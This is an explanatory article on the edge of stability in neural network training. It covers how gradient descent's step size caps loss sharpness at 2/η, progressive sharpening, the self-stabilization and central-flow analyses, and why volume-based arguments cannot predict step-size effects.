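# The edge of stability: how the step size of gradient descent limits which solutions it reaches, and why volume arguments do not predict it

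## Step size, curvature and the choice among solutions

The edge of stability is a regime in neural network training in which the curvature of the loss stays near a limit that depends only on the step size of the training algorithm. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named the regime in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) and found it in many kinds of network. A modern network can fit its training data in a huge number of ways, some of which work well on new data and some badly, and a limit on curvature excludes some of them. Researchers disagree about how much the step size explains about the trained network. The dispute depends on a few facts about gradient descent that can be derived with basic calculus and a little linear algebra.

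### Weights, loss and the update

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Given an input x (the pixels of a photograph, say) and a setting w of the weights, the formula returns an output f(x; w), perhaps a score for each of ten categories. Training starts from a collection of inputs with known answers. The training loss L(w) is the network's error averaged over that collection. With squared error and n examples it is

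L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²,

which is zero exactly when the network reproduces every known answer.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent begins at random weights and repeatedly moves the opposite way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)).

η is the step size, which many papers call the learning rate. In full-batch gradient descent, every training example contributes to every step. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step, but the full-batch version is easier to reason about because it has no randomness after initialization. Once the network, data, loss and initial weights are fixed, η alone determines the path.

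### Many solutions, and which of them differ

In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) trained a network with 898,510 weights on 1,000 pictures of clothing. Even if each picture imposes ten equations, one for each category, the weights have to satisfy only 10,000 equations. If those equations are independent and can all be satisfied, the solutions form a surface of about 888,000 dimensions. So even if we know that training will reach zero loss, we know very little about where in weight space it will stop.

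Many points on that surface represent the same solution. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) use the term parameter-function map for the map from each weight setting to the function the network computes. Many settings map to the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, does not change the outputs. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) gives an exact count of the minima for a simple one-layer network learning to copy another. If both networks have n units, there are n! isolated minima, one for each ordering of the units. If the learner has an extra unit, the isolated points become a continuum, because two units can split the contribution of one in any proportion.

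An even smaller case is a network with two weights, u and v, that computes f(x) = u·v·x and is trained on a single example, x = 1 with answer 6. Every pair with uv = 6 fits this example. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) are far apart in weight space, but both compute f(x) = 6x.

Other solutions do disagree, since training data constrain a network only at the training inputs. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which the limits of that constraint are exact. The learner has to recover an unknown matrix from fewer linear measurements than the matrix has entries. Any matrix that fits the measurements also gives the right answer for every linear combination of them. The data by themselves do not constrain the answer at all in directions perpendicular to all the measurements.

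Image networks that fit the same training data perfectly can disagree widely on unseen images. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18, a standard network, on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset until it classified every training image correctly. From an ordinary random start, it classified about 85% of unseen images correctly. When they trained it first on random labels and then on the true ones, it again classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on unseen images was 56%. Both runs used plain SGD with the same step size schedule, so the starting point produced the gap. The experiment shows that perfect fits can be very different functions, but not whether the step size affects which one training reaches.

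### Curvature and the number 2/η

For a function of one variable, curvature is the second derivative. A loss with p weights has p² second derivatives, one for each ordered pair of weights, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In this report, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. Other authors have used the word for several related quantities, often as part of a theory of generalisation, but the definition here does not depend on any such theory.

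In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 6)², the sharpness at any solution is u² + v². The solutions (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same function, but the sharpness is 13 at the first and 37 at the second.

The reason sharpness matters for training appears already in one dimension. Take the quadratic loss ½ax² + bx + c with a > 0, whose curvature is a everywhere and whose minimum lies at x* = −b/a. Its derivative is ax + b, so the update is x(t+1) = x(t) − η(ax(t) + b). Subtract x* from both sides and the error obeys

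x(t+1) − x* = (1 − ηa)(x(t) − x*).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. If ηa is less than 1, this factor is positive and x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so x jumps over the minimum at every step but still gets closer to it. If ηa is exactly 2, x alternates between two points forever, and above 2 the jumps grow without limit. The stability threshold of gradient descent is therefore a = 2/η.

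With more dimensions, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic bowl whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is about 22.2, which is above both eigenvalues. Each step multiplies the error along the steep direction by −0.8 and the error along the shallow direction by 0.91, so gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 the threshold falls to about 18.2, which is below the larger eigenvalue. The shallow direction converges slightly faster, with a factor of 0.89, but the steep direction has a factor of −1.2, and after fifty steps the error along it has grown about nine-thousandfold. Even in a network with a million weights, one such direction is enough to cause divergence unless the starting error along it is exactly zero, which has probability zero for random initial weights.

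A quadratic built from the gradient and the Hessian approximates a neural network's loss near any given point, and near a minimum this approximation determines whether gradient descent is stable. Gradient descent with step size η can come to rest at a minimum only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η. Such a minimum is called stable. At a sharper minimum, even a tiny disturbance along the sharpest direction grows until the weights leave the neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the step size therefore limits which solutions gradient descent can settle at. At η = 0.01 the sharpness can be as high as 200, while at η = 0.5 the limit is 4. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.1 puts the limit at 20, so gradient descent can settle at (2, 3) but not at (1, 6), although both pairs of weights give the same function.

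This condition limits where gradient descent can stay but doesn't determine which minimum it will reach. At η = 0.01, for example, a minimum of sharpness 3 and one of sharpness 150 both satisfy it. The condition also depends on the quadratic approximation being informative at the minimum. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the Hessian vanishes at the minima, so Wu and colleagues used squared error in their experiments.

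### The descent lemma and what it led people to expect

The number 2/η also appears in a classical result about progress from step to step, the descent lemma. Suppose the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere. To first order, a step of −η∇L lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. Curvature can give back at most ½ℓη²‖∇L‖². Put together, as in the version that Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state,

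L(w(t+1)) ≤ L(w(t)) − ½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L(w(t))‖².

If η is below 2/ℓ and the gradient is not zero, the loss must fall. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/ℓ, which became a popular rule for setting the step size. On a quadratic, any step size above 2/ℓ makes the loss diverge, so the limit is tight.

The lemma is an inequality based on a worst case. Litman (2026) derives an exact counterpart in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*. If d is the step taken and r is a weighted average of the curvature in the direction of d between the old point and the new one, then the loss changes by exactly −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr), so it falls whenever r is below 2/η. This holds even if the loss is not quadratic. The formula also shows that the lemma's bound can be loose. A step can point mostly along directions of low curvature, so the loss can keep falling for a while even where the sharpness has passed the threshold.

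In real neural networks, the sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η during training and hover there. People who reasoned from the lemma expected it to stay below that threshold throughout any training run that converged. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this expectation with a stable region, made up of all weight settings with sharpness at most 2/η, that gradient descent never leaves. Many proofs that gradient descent converges assume a bound on the sharpness, at least along the path that training takes, and some conclude that a neural network's loss goes down at every step. Practical advice followed the same reasoning and recommended keeping η no larger than 2 divided by the current sharpness, and ideally at half that limit.

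### Gradient flow

Had the expectation been right, the step size would mostly have set the pace of training, and theorists could have idealised it away. The standard way to do so is gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows as η goes to zero:

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

Time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by η, so 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 50 steps at η = 0.02 both cover one unit of time. On the one-dimensional quadratic, gradient flow shrinks the error as e^(−at) for every positive a and never overshoots. The threshold 2/η goes to infinity as η goes to zero, so gradient flow can converge to a minimum of any sharpness. Each starting point still leads to one solution, but that solution cannot depend on the step size, which has dropped out of the equation. Any difference between the solutions that gradient descent and gradient flow reach from the same initial weights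 is therefore an effect of taking steps of finite size.

### Two answers to one question

One view is that training reaches the solution with the most volume. Volume can be measured by prior-weighted sampling, which draws weights at random from the distribution that initialises the network and discards every draw that fails to fit the training data. The volume of a group of solutions is its share of the remaining draws. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran a version of this sampling, called guess-and-check, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that work on new data have far more volume than those that do not, so almost any method of fitting the training data would find a good one. More broadly, a volume argument is any argument that makes the probability of a solution depend on how much weight space, under some fixed measure, leads to it. The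 other view is that the solution depends on the dynamics of training, because the update rule carries the weights from their starting point to a particular solution, which may have very little volume. Mingard and colleagues state the contrast as two probabilities for the same function, the chance that prior-weighted sampling yields it and the chance that an optimiser reaches it. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe the optimiser's own bias as the prevailing explanation of why trained networks work on new data, and recent tests of the volume hypothesis as seemingly contradictory.

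Increasing the step size η of gradient descent shrinks the set of stable minima but doesn't change the architecture, the data or the distribution of initial weights. A volume argument based only on those three factors therefore can't predict how η affects which solutions training reaches.

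## What full-batch training runs show

To find out whether sharpness reaches the stability limit during training, Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness at regular intervals. Their main example was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, which they trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until it classified 99% of them correctly. In one run with squared error, they set η to 2/600, which puts the stability threshold at 600. Sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose for the rest of training without reaching the threshold. They named this tendency to rise "progressive sharpening".

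Sharpness stopped rising earlier at larger step sizes. Each network was trained at several step sizes, chosen so that the thresholds 2/η were evenly spaced between the sharpness at initialization and the highest sharpness under gradient flow. Each time, sharpness climbed to about 2/η and levelled off. This happened in eleven fully connected and convolutional architectures, with both squared error and cross-entropy, and also in a 20-layer linear network and a Transformer. The Transformer was trained for 15,000 steps to predict words in WikiText-2. Full-batch training is slow, so most of the networks were small and the Transformer run stopped before training was complete.

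### One run at step size 0.01

At η = 0.01 the threshold 2/η is 200. The sharpness of the fully connected network rose past 200, and up to then the loss had fallen at every step. Cohen and colleagues then tracked the weights along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue at the crossing. The weights began to jump from side to side in this direction, and the jumps grew, as they would on a quadratic with curvature above 2/η. The jumps were at first too small to affect the loss noticeably, but about 215 steps after the crossing they were large enough to make it spike.

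On a quadratic, the loss would have kept growing. In the network it came back down, and over the following hundreds of steps it moved up and down but fell overall, while the sharpness stayed close to 200. (The oscillation itself pushes sharpness back down, by a mechanism that the next section derives.)

They also tested how long the quadratic approximation remains useful. At several points in a run with this step size, they replaced the network's loss with its quadratic approximation around the current weights and continued gradient descent. The approximate loss followed the true one closely when they switched at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, before the run had reached the edge of stability. After switches at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, the approximate loss quickly blew up while the true loss kept falling.

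With squared error, the sharpness hovers very slightly above 2/η. With cross-entropy the gap is somewhat larger, for reasons that Cohen and colleagues could not identify. The step size also affects eigenvalues other than the largest. When they tracked the top six, all of them rose to just above 2/η with squared error and levelled off there, while with cross-entropy some of the smaller ones levelled off below it.

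### Changing only the step size

Runs with different step sizes are easiest to compare when plotted against gradient flow time (steps multiplied by η). For the fully connected network, the sharpness curves then coincide until each run reaches its own threshold. A run at η = 0.02 leaves the shared curve at a sharpness of 100, while a run at η = 0.01 stays on it up to 200.

Two networks can have the same sharpness but different weights, so Cohen and colleagues also estimated the distance in weight space between each run and a close numerical approximation of gradient flow. The distance stayed near zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, and then it began to grow. Gradient descent therefore stays close to the gradient flow path and reaches practically the same solution at every step size below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the highest sharpness along that path. A larger step size takes the weights off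 the path, and the larger it is, the earlier this happens.

The rule doesn't hold for every network. The Transformer, the 20-layer linear network and some networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero) drifted from gradient flow from the beginning. Their sharpness still levelled off near 2/η, but the step size affected their path even before that.

In another experiment they changed the step size in the middle of a run. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. The network, data and weights were the same just before and after the cut, so the step size must have been holding the sharpness at 200. They repeated the experiment on a convolutional network and with both losses. Each time, the sharpness rose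 after the cut until it reached the new threshold or training ended. They compare gradient descent at the edge of stability to an algorithm that minimises the loss subject to the constraint that sharpness stay at or below 2/η.

Step size schedules usually start with a large η and shrink it during training. Each cut raises the limit on sharpness. If η goes from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold 2/η goes from 20 to 200, and the sharpness can follow if there is enough training left. So we shouldn't expect the final sharpness to reflect the large step size at the start. The early step size could still affect the solution, because by the time of the cut it has moved the weights to a place that gradient flow from the same initialization would not have visited. We can't determine from sharpness measurements how much of that difference survives.

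Cohen and colleagues compared a fixed η of 1 divided by the initial sharpness with the classical rule for keeping training stable, which continually resets η to 1 divided by the current sharpness. The fixed step size trained the network faster, although it often made the loss go up from one step to the next. The classical rule was slower because progressive sharpening made its steps smaller and smaller. The fixed step size also trained faster when both methods used 1.9 in place of 1.

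### How far sharpness rises without the limit

Gradient flow shows how high the sharpness would rise without instability. Cohen and colleagues approximated it numerically to train a VGG, a standard image classifier, with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. By the time the network reached 99% training accuracy, the sharpness had risen from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6.

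To stay stable throughout training, gradient descent would need a step size below 2/2227.6, or about 0.0009. Gradient flow finished at time 14.91, so this would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, gradient descent finished in 329 steps. The stability threshold at that step size is 12.5, about 0.6% of the peak sharpness under gradient flow.

They made the same comparison for a VGG without batch normalisation and for a ResNet. They stopped gradient flow early on both because running it to the end would have taken too much compute, so the step counts below are for reaching the partial training accuracy at which it stopped.

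| Network | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness under gradient flow | Training accuracy | Steps at a stable step size | Steps at a larger step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalisation | 6.3 | 2227.6 | 99% | at least 16,622 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2461.8 | 37.1% | at least 9,876 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | at least 26,923 | 99 (η = 2.0) |

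Nobody would train these networks with a step size small enough to avoid the edge of stability, so in practice full-batch gradient descent keeps them at a far lower sharpness than gradient flow would reach. This doesn't show that they classify new images better. Cohen and colleagues explicitly decline to claim a connection between sharpness and generalisation, and they write that they don't know whether sharp solutions differ from flatter ones in any important way.

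### Precursors and the catapult effect

Other researchers had seen parts of this before 2021. Wu and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the sharpness at the solutions they found was close to 2/η, although stability only requires it to be no higher. Progressive sharpening explains why, since the sharpness keeps rising until it reaches that threshold. In 2019, Jastrzębski and several co-authors tracked sharpness during minibatch training and, according to Cohen and colleagues, saw it rise to a peak that was lower for larger step sizes and smaller batches. When they removed the part of each update along the sharpest direction, the sharpness rose further than usual, which suggests that movement in that direction had been limiting it.

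A year later, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, came close to predicting the edge of stability. In their simplified model of training, sharpness λ increases while training is stable along the sharpest direction and decreases when it is not. Their condition for stability is

(1 − ηλ)² + (a term for minibatch noise) ≤ 1.

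With the full batch, the noise term in the stability condition used by Jastrzębski and colleagues is zero, and the condition is equivalent to λ ≤ 2/η, where λ is the sharpness and η is the step size. Cohen and colleagues credit them with conjecturing the edge of stability. Jastrzębski and colleagues did not observe it, because they ran only minibatch experiments, in which the sharpness need not settle at 2/η.

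All of these runs start below the threshold. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied what happens when the curvature is already above 2/η at initialization. They solved a model with two lists of n weights, u and v, whose output on a single example is f = u·v/√n. The correct answer is 0, so the loss is f²/2. Let λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which is equal to the sharpness at any solution. One step of gradient descent then changes f and λ as follows:

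f(t+1) = (1 − ηλ(t) + ηf(t)²·η/n) f(t),

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + (ηf(t)²/n)(ηλ(t) − 4).

If λ starts between 2/η and 4/η, the output grows at first, as it would on a quadratic. But ηλ − 4 is negative, so every step also lowers λ, by an amount proportional to f². This reduction is negligible while f is small but large once f² is comparable to n. For example, suppose η = 1 and n = 1,000, so the threshold 2/η is 2, and training starts at f = 1 and λ = 3. In the first four steps, the size of f grows from 1 to about 15, while λ falls only to 2.9. Three steps later λ is about 0.3, and from then on f shrinks to zero.

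Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect because the weights are thrown out of a sharp region and land in a flatter one. If λ starts below 2/η, it barely changes in a wide network, and if it starts above 4/η, training diverges. They found that deep networks with ReLU units could still train at step sizes up to roughly 12 divided by the initial curvature, and that step sizes in the catapult range often gave the best accuracy on new data. Cohen and colleagues suggest one could think of the edge of stability as an endless series of tiny catapults, although the original effect is a single event early in training.

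### When sharpness rises little, or falls

With cross-entropy, sharpness usually drops near the end of training. The two-class case shows why. The Hessian is approximately the average of p(1 − p)·ggᵀ over the training examples, where p is the probability that the network assigns to an example's correct class and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. The ggᵀ part tends to grow during training, which is the form progressive sharpening takes here. But once the network classifies nearly everything correctly, further training pushes p towards 1 and p(1 − p) towards zero. When Cohen and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars, the largest eigenvalue of the average of ggᵀ was still rising when the sharpness began to fall. Measuring the sharpness only at the end of such a run could therefore miss the time it spent at the edge.

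Some networks never get near the edge at moderate step sizes because their sharpness hardly rises. In the gradient flow experiments of Cohen and colleagues, sharpness rose less in wider networks, in shallower ones and with fewer training examples. It rose much more on harder tasks. When they fitted a small network to 20 points on a polynomial curve, the sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 at degree 3, 3.2 at degree 4 and 63.5 at degree 5. The finding about width came from runs with cross-entropy, and Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, report that it may not hold for squared error.

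In some settings, the overall trend in sharpness is downward. In one network with both batch normalisation and squared error, the sharpness started high, fell steeply as soon as training began and never returned to its initial value. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that when networks train on inputs altered to cause errors, sharpness rises at first, as usual, but then oscillates with a downward trend.

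### What causes progressive sharpening

In the network with two weights from the previous section, fitting the data requires larger weights, which increase the sharpness. If gradient flow starts at u = v = 1 with loss ½(uv − 6)², the two weights stay equal and grow until their product is 6. The sharpness starts at 5, falls to 3 when the product reaches 3, and then rises to 12 at the solution. The final rise comes from the size of the weights, because the output changes at rate v when u changes and at rate u when v changes.

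Yoo and colleagues extend this idea to a linear network with D layers, one unit in each hidden layer and any number of training examples. They define the difficulty Q of a dataset as the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a plain linear model fits it exactly. Q is large if the answers depend on patterns that are faint in the inputs. If the layers start out balanced in size, the sharpness at the end of gradient flow is roughly

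(σ₁²/N)·Q^((D−1)/D),

where N is the number of examples and σ₁ measures the strongest pattern in the inputs. For pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the average Q was 0.22 with 100 images and 44.44 with 1,000. The formula therefore predicts more sharpening with more data. It also predicts that extra layers increase the sharpness when Q is above 1 and reduce it when Q is below 1.

Yoo and colleagues then tested the formula on wider networks that didn't meet its assumptions. Across random datasets, its predictions had a correlation with the measured final sharpness of 0.99 for a five-layer linear network on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 for a four-layer nonlinear network on photographs of house numbers. The predicted and measured values were not on the same scale, however. The amount of sharpening in fairly simple networks is therefore partly predictable from the data, but Yoo and colleagues describe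 the mechanism in general as poorly understood.

Work from 2026 supports a role for the network and the data, but does not identify a single cause. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of step sizes, using batches of 4,096 images, so the runs were not quite full-batch. Below the edge, sharpness first fell and then rose, much as in the two-weight example. Once they had adjusted for how much each optimiser scales its steps, the shape of the curve depended on the architecture and hardly at all on the optimiser. Progressive sharpening did not appear when the step size was so large that the sharpness settled below its initial value. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) links the early fall and later rise in two-layer linear networks to the weights, which first shrink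 and then grow.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) contains a proof in which sharpness rises past 2/η because training moves the network's scores for some examples closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is most curved. This increases the factor p(1 − p), whereas Cohen and colleagues saw sharpening mainly in ggᵀ. Rosenfeld and Risteski proposed another explanation in 2024, in which a few unusual examples pull the weights in opposite directions.

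These accounts could each be right about different networks or stages of training. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a condition that covers all of them. A small gradient step raises the sharpness S if −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩ is positive, meaning that the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. The condition doesn't explain why this happens so often in neural networks. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) criticises earlier theory for relying on assumptions that are hard to verify, including the assumption that progressive sharpening occurs. The best-known explanation of what happens at the threshold, by Damian and colleagues, also assumes that sharpness rises and derives what stops it.

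## How oscillation pushes sharpness back down

On a quadratic loss, the jumps along the sharpest direction would keep growing once the sharpness passed 2/η. But a neural network's curvature changes as the weights move. Damian and colleagues showed that the jumps push the weights towards lower sharpness, and that this push grows as the square of the jump's size. They called this feedback self-stabilization.

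### A valley that gets wider

Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, illustrate the edge of stability with a loss of two variables:

L(a, b) = (1 + a²)b².

The loss is zero wherever b = 0, so the solutions form a straight valley floor, and a is the position along it. The sharpness at a solution is 2(1 + a²), which means that the valley is widest at a = 0 and gets narrower in both directions. One step of gradient descent changes a and b as follows:

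a → (1 − 2ηb²)a,

b → (1 − 2η(1 + a²))b.

At η = 0.1 the threshold 2/η is 20, and the solutions with |a| up to 3 are stable. Suppose training starts near an unstable solution, at a = 3.1 and b = 0.01. Each step multiplies b by about −1.12, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other and the jumps grow. Each step also reduces a by an amount that depends on b², so a shrinks whichever side the weights are on. Successive moves in b nearly cancel, but the reductions in a add up. Once a has fallen below 3, the jumps shrink, and training ends at about a = 2.89, where the sharpness is 18.7.

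### The term that a quadratic leaves out

The same thing happens in any smooth loss whose curvature varies. Let w be the midpoint of the oscillation, S the sharpness there and u the top eigenvector of the Hessian, with length 1. The current weights are at w + xu, so x is the displacement along the sharpest direction. The gradient at that point is

∇L(w + xu) = ∇L(w) + xS·u + (x²/2)·∇S(w) + smaller terms.

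In the Taylor expansion of the gradient, the term xS·u sends the weights back across the valley. On a quadratic loss, this is the last term. On other losses, the third derivatives contribute the next term, which is x²/2 times the gradient of uᵀHu, the curvature along u, where H is the Hessian and u is held fixed. This gradient equals the gradient of the sharpness, ∇S, provided that only one direction has the largest eigenvalue. Moving the weights also turns the top eigenvector slightly, but u is already the direction of greatest curvature, so a small turn has no first-order effect on the curvature along it.

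A step of −η times this gradient contains −(ηx²/2)∇S, so every step of gradient descent on the loss is also a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ηx²/2. On the valley floor, ∇S has length 4|a| and points away from a = 0. With b as the displacement, the extra term in the gradient is (b²/2)·4a = 2ab², which is the term that made a shrink.

### Two coupled updates

To follow the oscillation and the sharpness together, Damian and colleagues expand the loss around a reference point where the sharpness equals 2/η. They use three quantities besides x:

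- y is the current sharpness minus 2/η.
- α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness.
- β = ‖∇S‖² is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, which sets how strongly the oscillation lowers the sharpness.

Along u, gradient descent acts as it would on a quadratic with curvature 2/η + y, so it multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y), or −(1 + ηy). To first order, the sharpness changes by the dot product of ∇S with the step. The step contains −η∇L, which contributes ηα, and −(ηx²/2)∇S, which contributes −ηβx²/2. The two updates are therefore

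x → −(1 + ηy)x,

y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

This simplified version treats α and β as constants, takes ∇S to be perpendicular to u, and ignores any curvature along ∇L and ∇S.

Damian and colleagues divide the cycle into four stages. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y is positive, x grows by a factor of 1 + ηy per step, and this factor keeps increasing. When the size of x passes √(2α/β), the correction outweighs α and the sharpness starts to fall. The sharpness is still above the threshold, so x continues to grow and the fall speeds up. Finally, y becomes negative and x shrinks until the correction is negligible and the sharpness can rise again.

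For a numerical example, take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 10,000. The threshold is 200, the sharpness would rise by 1 per step without oscillation, and the correction takes over when the size of x passes √0.02, or about 0.141. Starting from x = 0.001 and y = 0, the updates give these values:

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 200.0 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 210.0 |
| 20 | 0.0060 | 220.0 |
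| 30 | 0.053 | 229.8 |
| 34 | 0.156 | 232.3 |
| 37 | 0.357 | 228.2 |
| 40 | 0.638 | 198.5 |
| 45 | 0.067 | 145.5 |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁹ | 200.2 |

The sharpness peaks at step 34, just as x passes 0.141, and is back under 200 by step 40. x is largest at that point, so it keeps pushing the sharpness down, to about 145, before x shrinks. The sharpness then rises by roughly 1 per step and passes 200 again at step 100.

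Peak sharpness depends on the size of the initial oscillation. When x starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the correction takes effect sooner, and sharpness peaks at about 222 at step 25.

The average of x² over a cycle does not depend on the starting point. If the sharpness ends a cycle where it began, its rises and falls have cancelled, which requires x² to average 2α/β. In the example, this average is 0.02, and ten of the hundred steps account for about 97% of it.

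In continuous time, the updates become a form of the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey. Damian and colleagues show that a certain combination of x and y then stays constant, so the two circle forever around a balance point at y = 0 and |x| = √(2α/β). The swings in sharpness are roughly proportional to √α, so faster progressive sharpening makes them larger. In real networks, the oscillation settled at the balance point after a few cycles. A fuller version of the equations, in which α and β vary and the curvature in other directions alters the effect of earlier pushes, predicts this settling.

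### Descent with a ceiling on sharpness

At the balance point, the oscillation cancels the part of each step that would raise the sharpness and leaves movement in most other directions alone. Damian and colleagues make this precise with a comparison path. At each point, the path takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest weights at which the sharpness is at most 2/η and the gradient has no component along u. The second condition keeps it on the valley floor. Apart from that condition, this is projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained problems, applied to the problem

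minimise L(w) subject to S(w) ≤ 2/η.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which gradient descent stays close to this path, and it predicts the size of the gap. The loss exceeds the loss on the comparison path by about x²/η. The comparison path is stable, so its loss falls steadily, while the oscillation adds a varying but bounded amount. The training loss can therefore rise from one step to the next and still fall over hundreds of steps.

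The conditions are fairly demanding. α must be positive along the whole comparison path, so progressive sharpening is an assumption. The second-largest eigenvalue must stay below c/η for some constant c less than 2, so only the largest can be near the threshold. The third derivatives must not change too quickly, and a substantial part of −∇L must point along ∇S. Several neglected terms must also be smaller than their worst-case size. Finally, the predicted oscillation must not drop below a fixed fraction of √(2α/β). This last condition matters in the numerical example, where the oscillation almost vanishes between peaks.

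The theorem covers a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), the same time scale as a small cycle around the balance point. Damian and colleagues say this limited stretch of training is not enough to prove convergence to a solution of the constrained problem.

Their experiments cover much longer periods. They trained three-layer fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer Transformer on SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. With squared error, gradient descent stayed close to the comparison path throughout training but moved steadily further from gradient flow. The fuller equations also tracked the loss and the sharpness. With logistic loss, the assumption about third derivatives often failed, and accurate predictions required a more general version of the equations.

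The same feedback may explain why warmup, the common practice of starting with a small step size and increasing it gradually, helps. If the sharpness at initialization is far above 2/η, the weights may diverge before the oscillation can reduce it. During warmup, each small increase in η leaves the sharpness only slightly above 2/η, so the oscillation can bring it down without the weights diverging.

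### Averaging out the oscillation

The exact sequence of jumps is sensitive to small differences in the starting point, so Cohen and colleagues' work on central flows describes only the average path, which is much simpler.

Let w now stand for the weights averaged over a short stretch of training. In the expansion of the gradient, xS·u averages to zero because x alternates in sign. The average of x² is not zero, and we can call it σ². If one step of gradient descent takes η units of time, the average weights follow

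dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w).

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, but σ² is still unknown. To find it, Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness along this path changes at the rate α − ½σ²β, where α and β now take their values at the current weights. The rate is zero only if

σ² = 2α/β,

the same average as over a full cycle of the paired updates. The details of the jumps have dropped out, and only their variance matters. Substituting it gives the central flow for one unstable direction:

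dw/dt = −[∇L − ((∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²)∇S].

The expression in brackets is the loss gradient without its component along ∇S. The path reaches the boundary of the region where S(w) ≤ 2/η and then moves along it. Suppose −∇L = (3, 1) and ∇S = (2, 0). Then α = 6, β = 4 and σ² = 3, so the sharpness penalty contributes −(3, 0), and the weights move in the direction (0, 1). The loss falls at rate 1, compared with 10 under gradient flow from the same point. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same weights.

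In the central flow approximation, the step size η affects which solution training reaches only through the limit on sharpness. A larger η lowers that limit and so changes the path, as in the full-batch runs, where each run departed from the gradient flow path at its own sharpness threshold. A larger η also covers more time per step, but this only speeds up training along the same path.

### Several unstable directions

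The 2021 full-batch measurements showed several eigenvalues reaching 2/η one after another. Damian and colleagues left open the case where more than one eigenvalue is unstable. Their training runs became much more chaotic once a second eigenvalue was unstable, and the sharpness may have no well-defined gradient where two eigenvalues tie for the largest. The number of interacting quantities also grows roughly as k², where k is the number of unstable directions.

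Averaging makes the problem manageable. Cohen and colleagues replace the variance σ² with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the weights oscillate in each unstable direction and how those oscillations are correlated. The penalty on sharpness becomes a penalty on curvature weighted by Σ. Three conditions determine the matrix:

- No eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η.
- The weights may oscillate only in directions whose eigenvalue is exactly 2/η.
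- The variance in every direction must be zero or positive.

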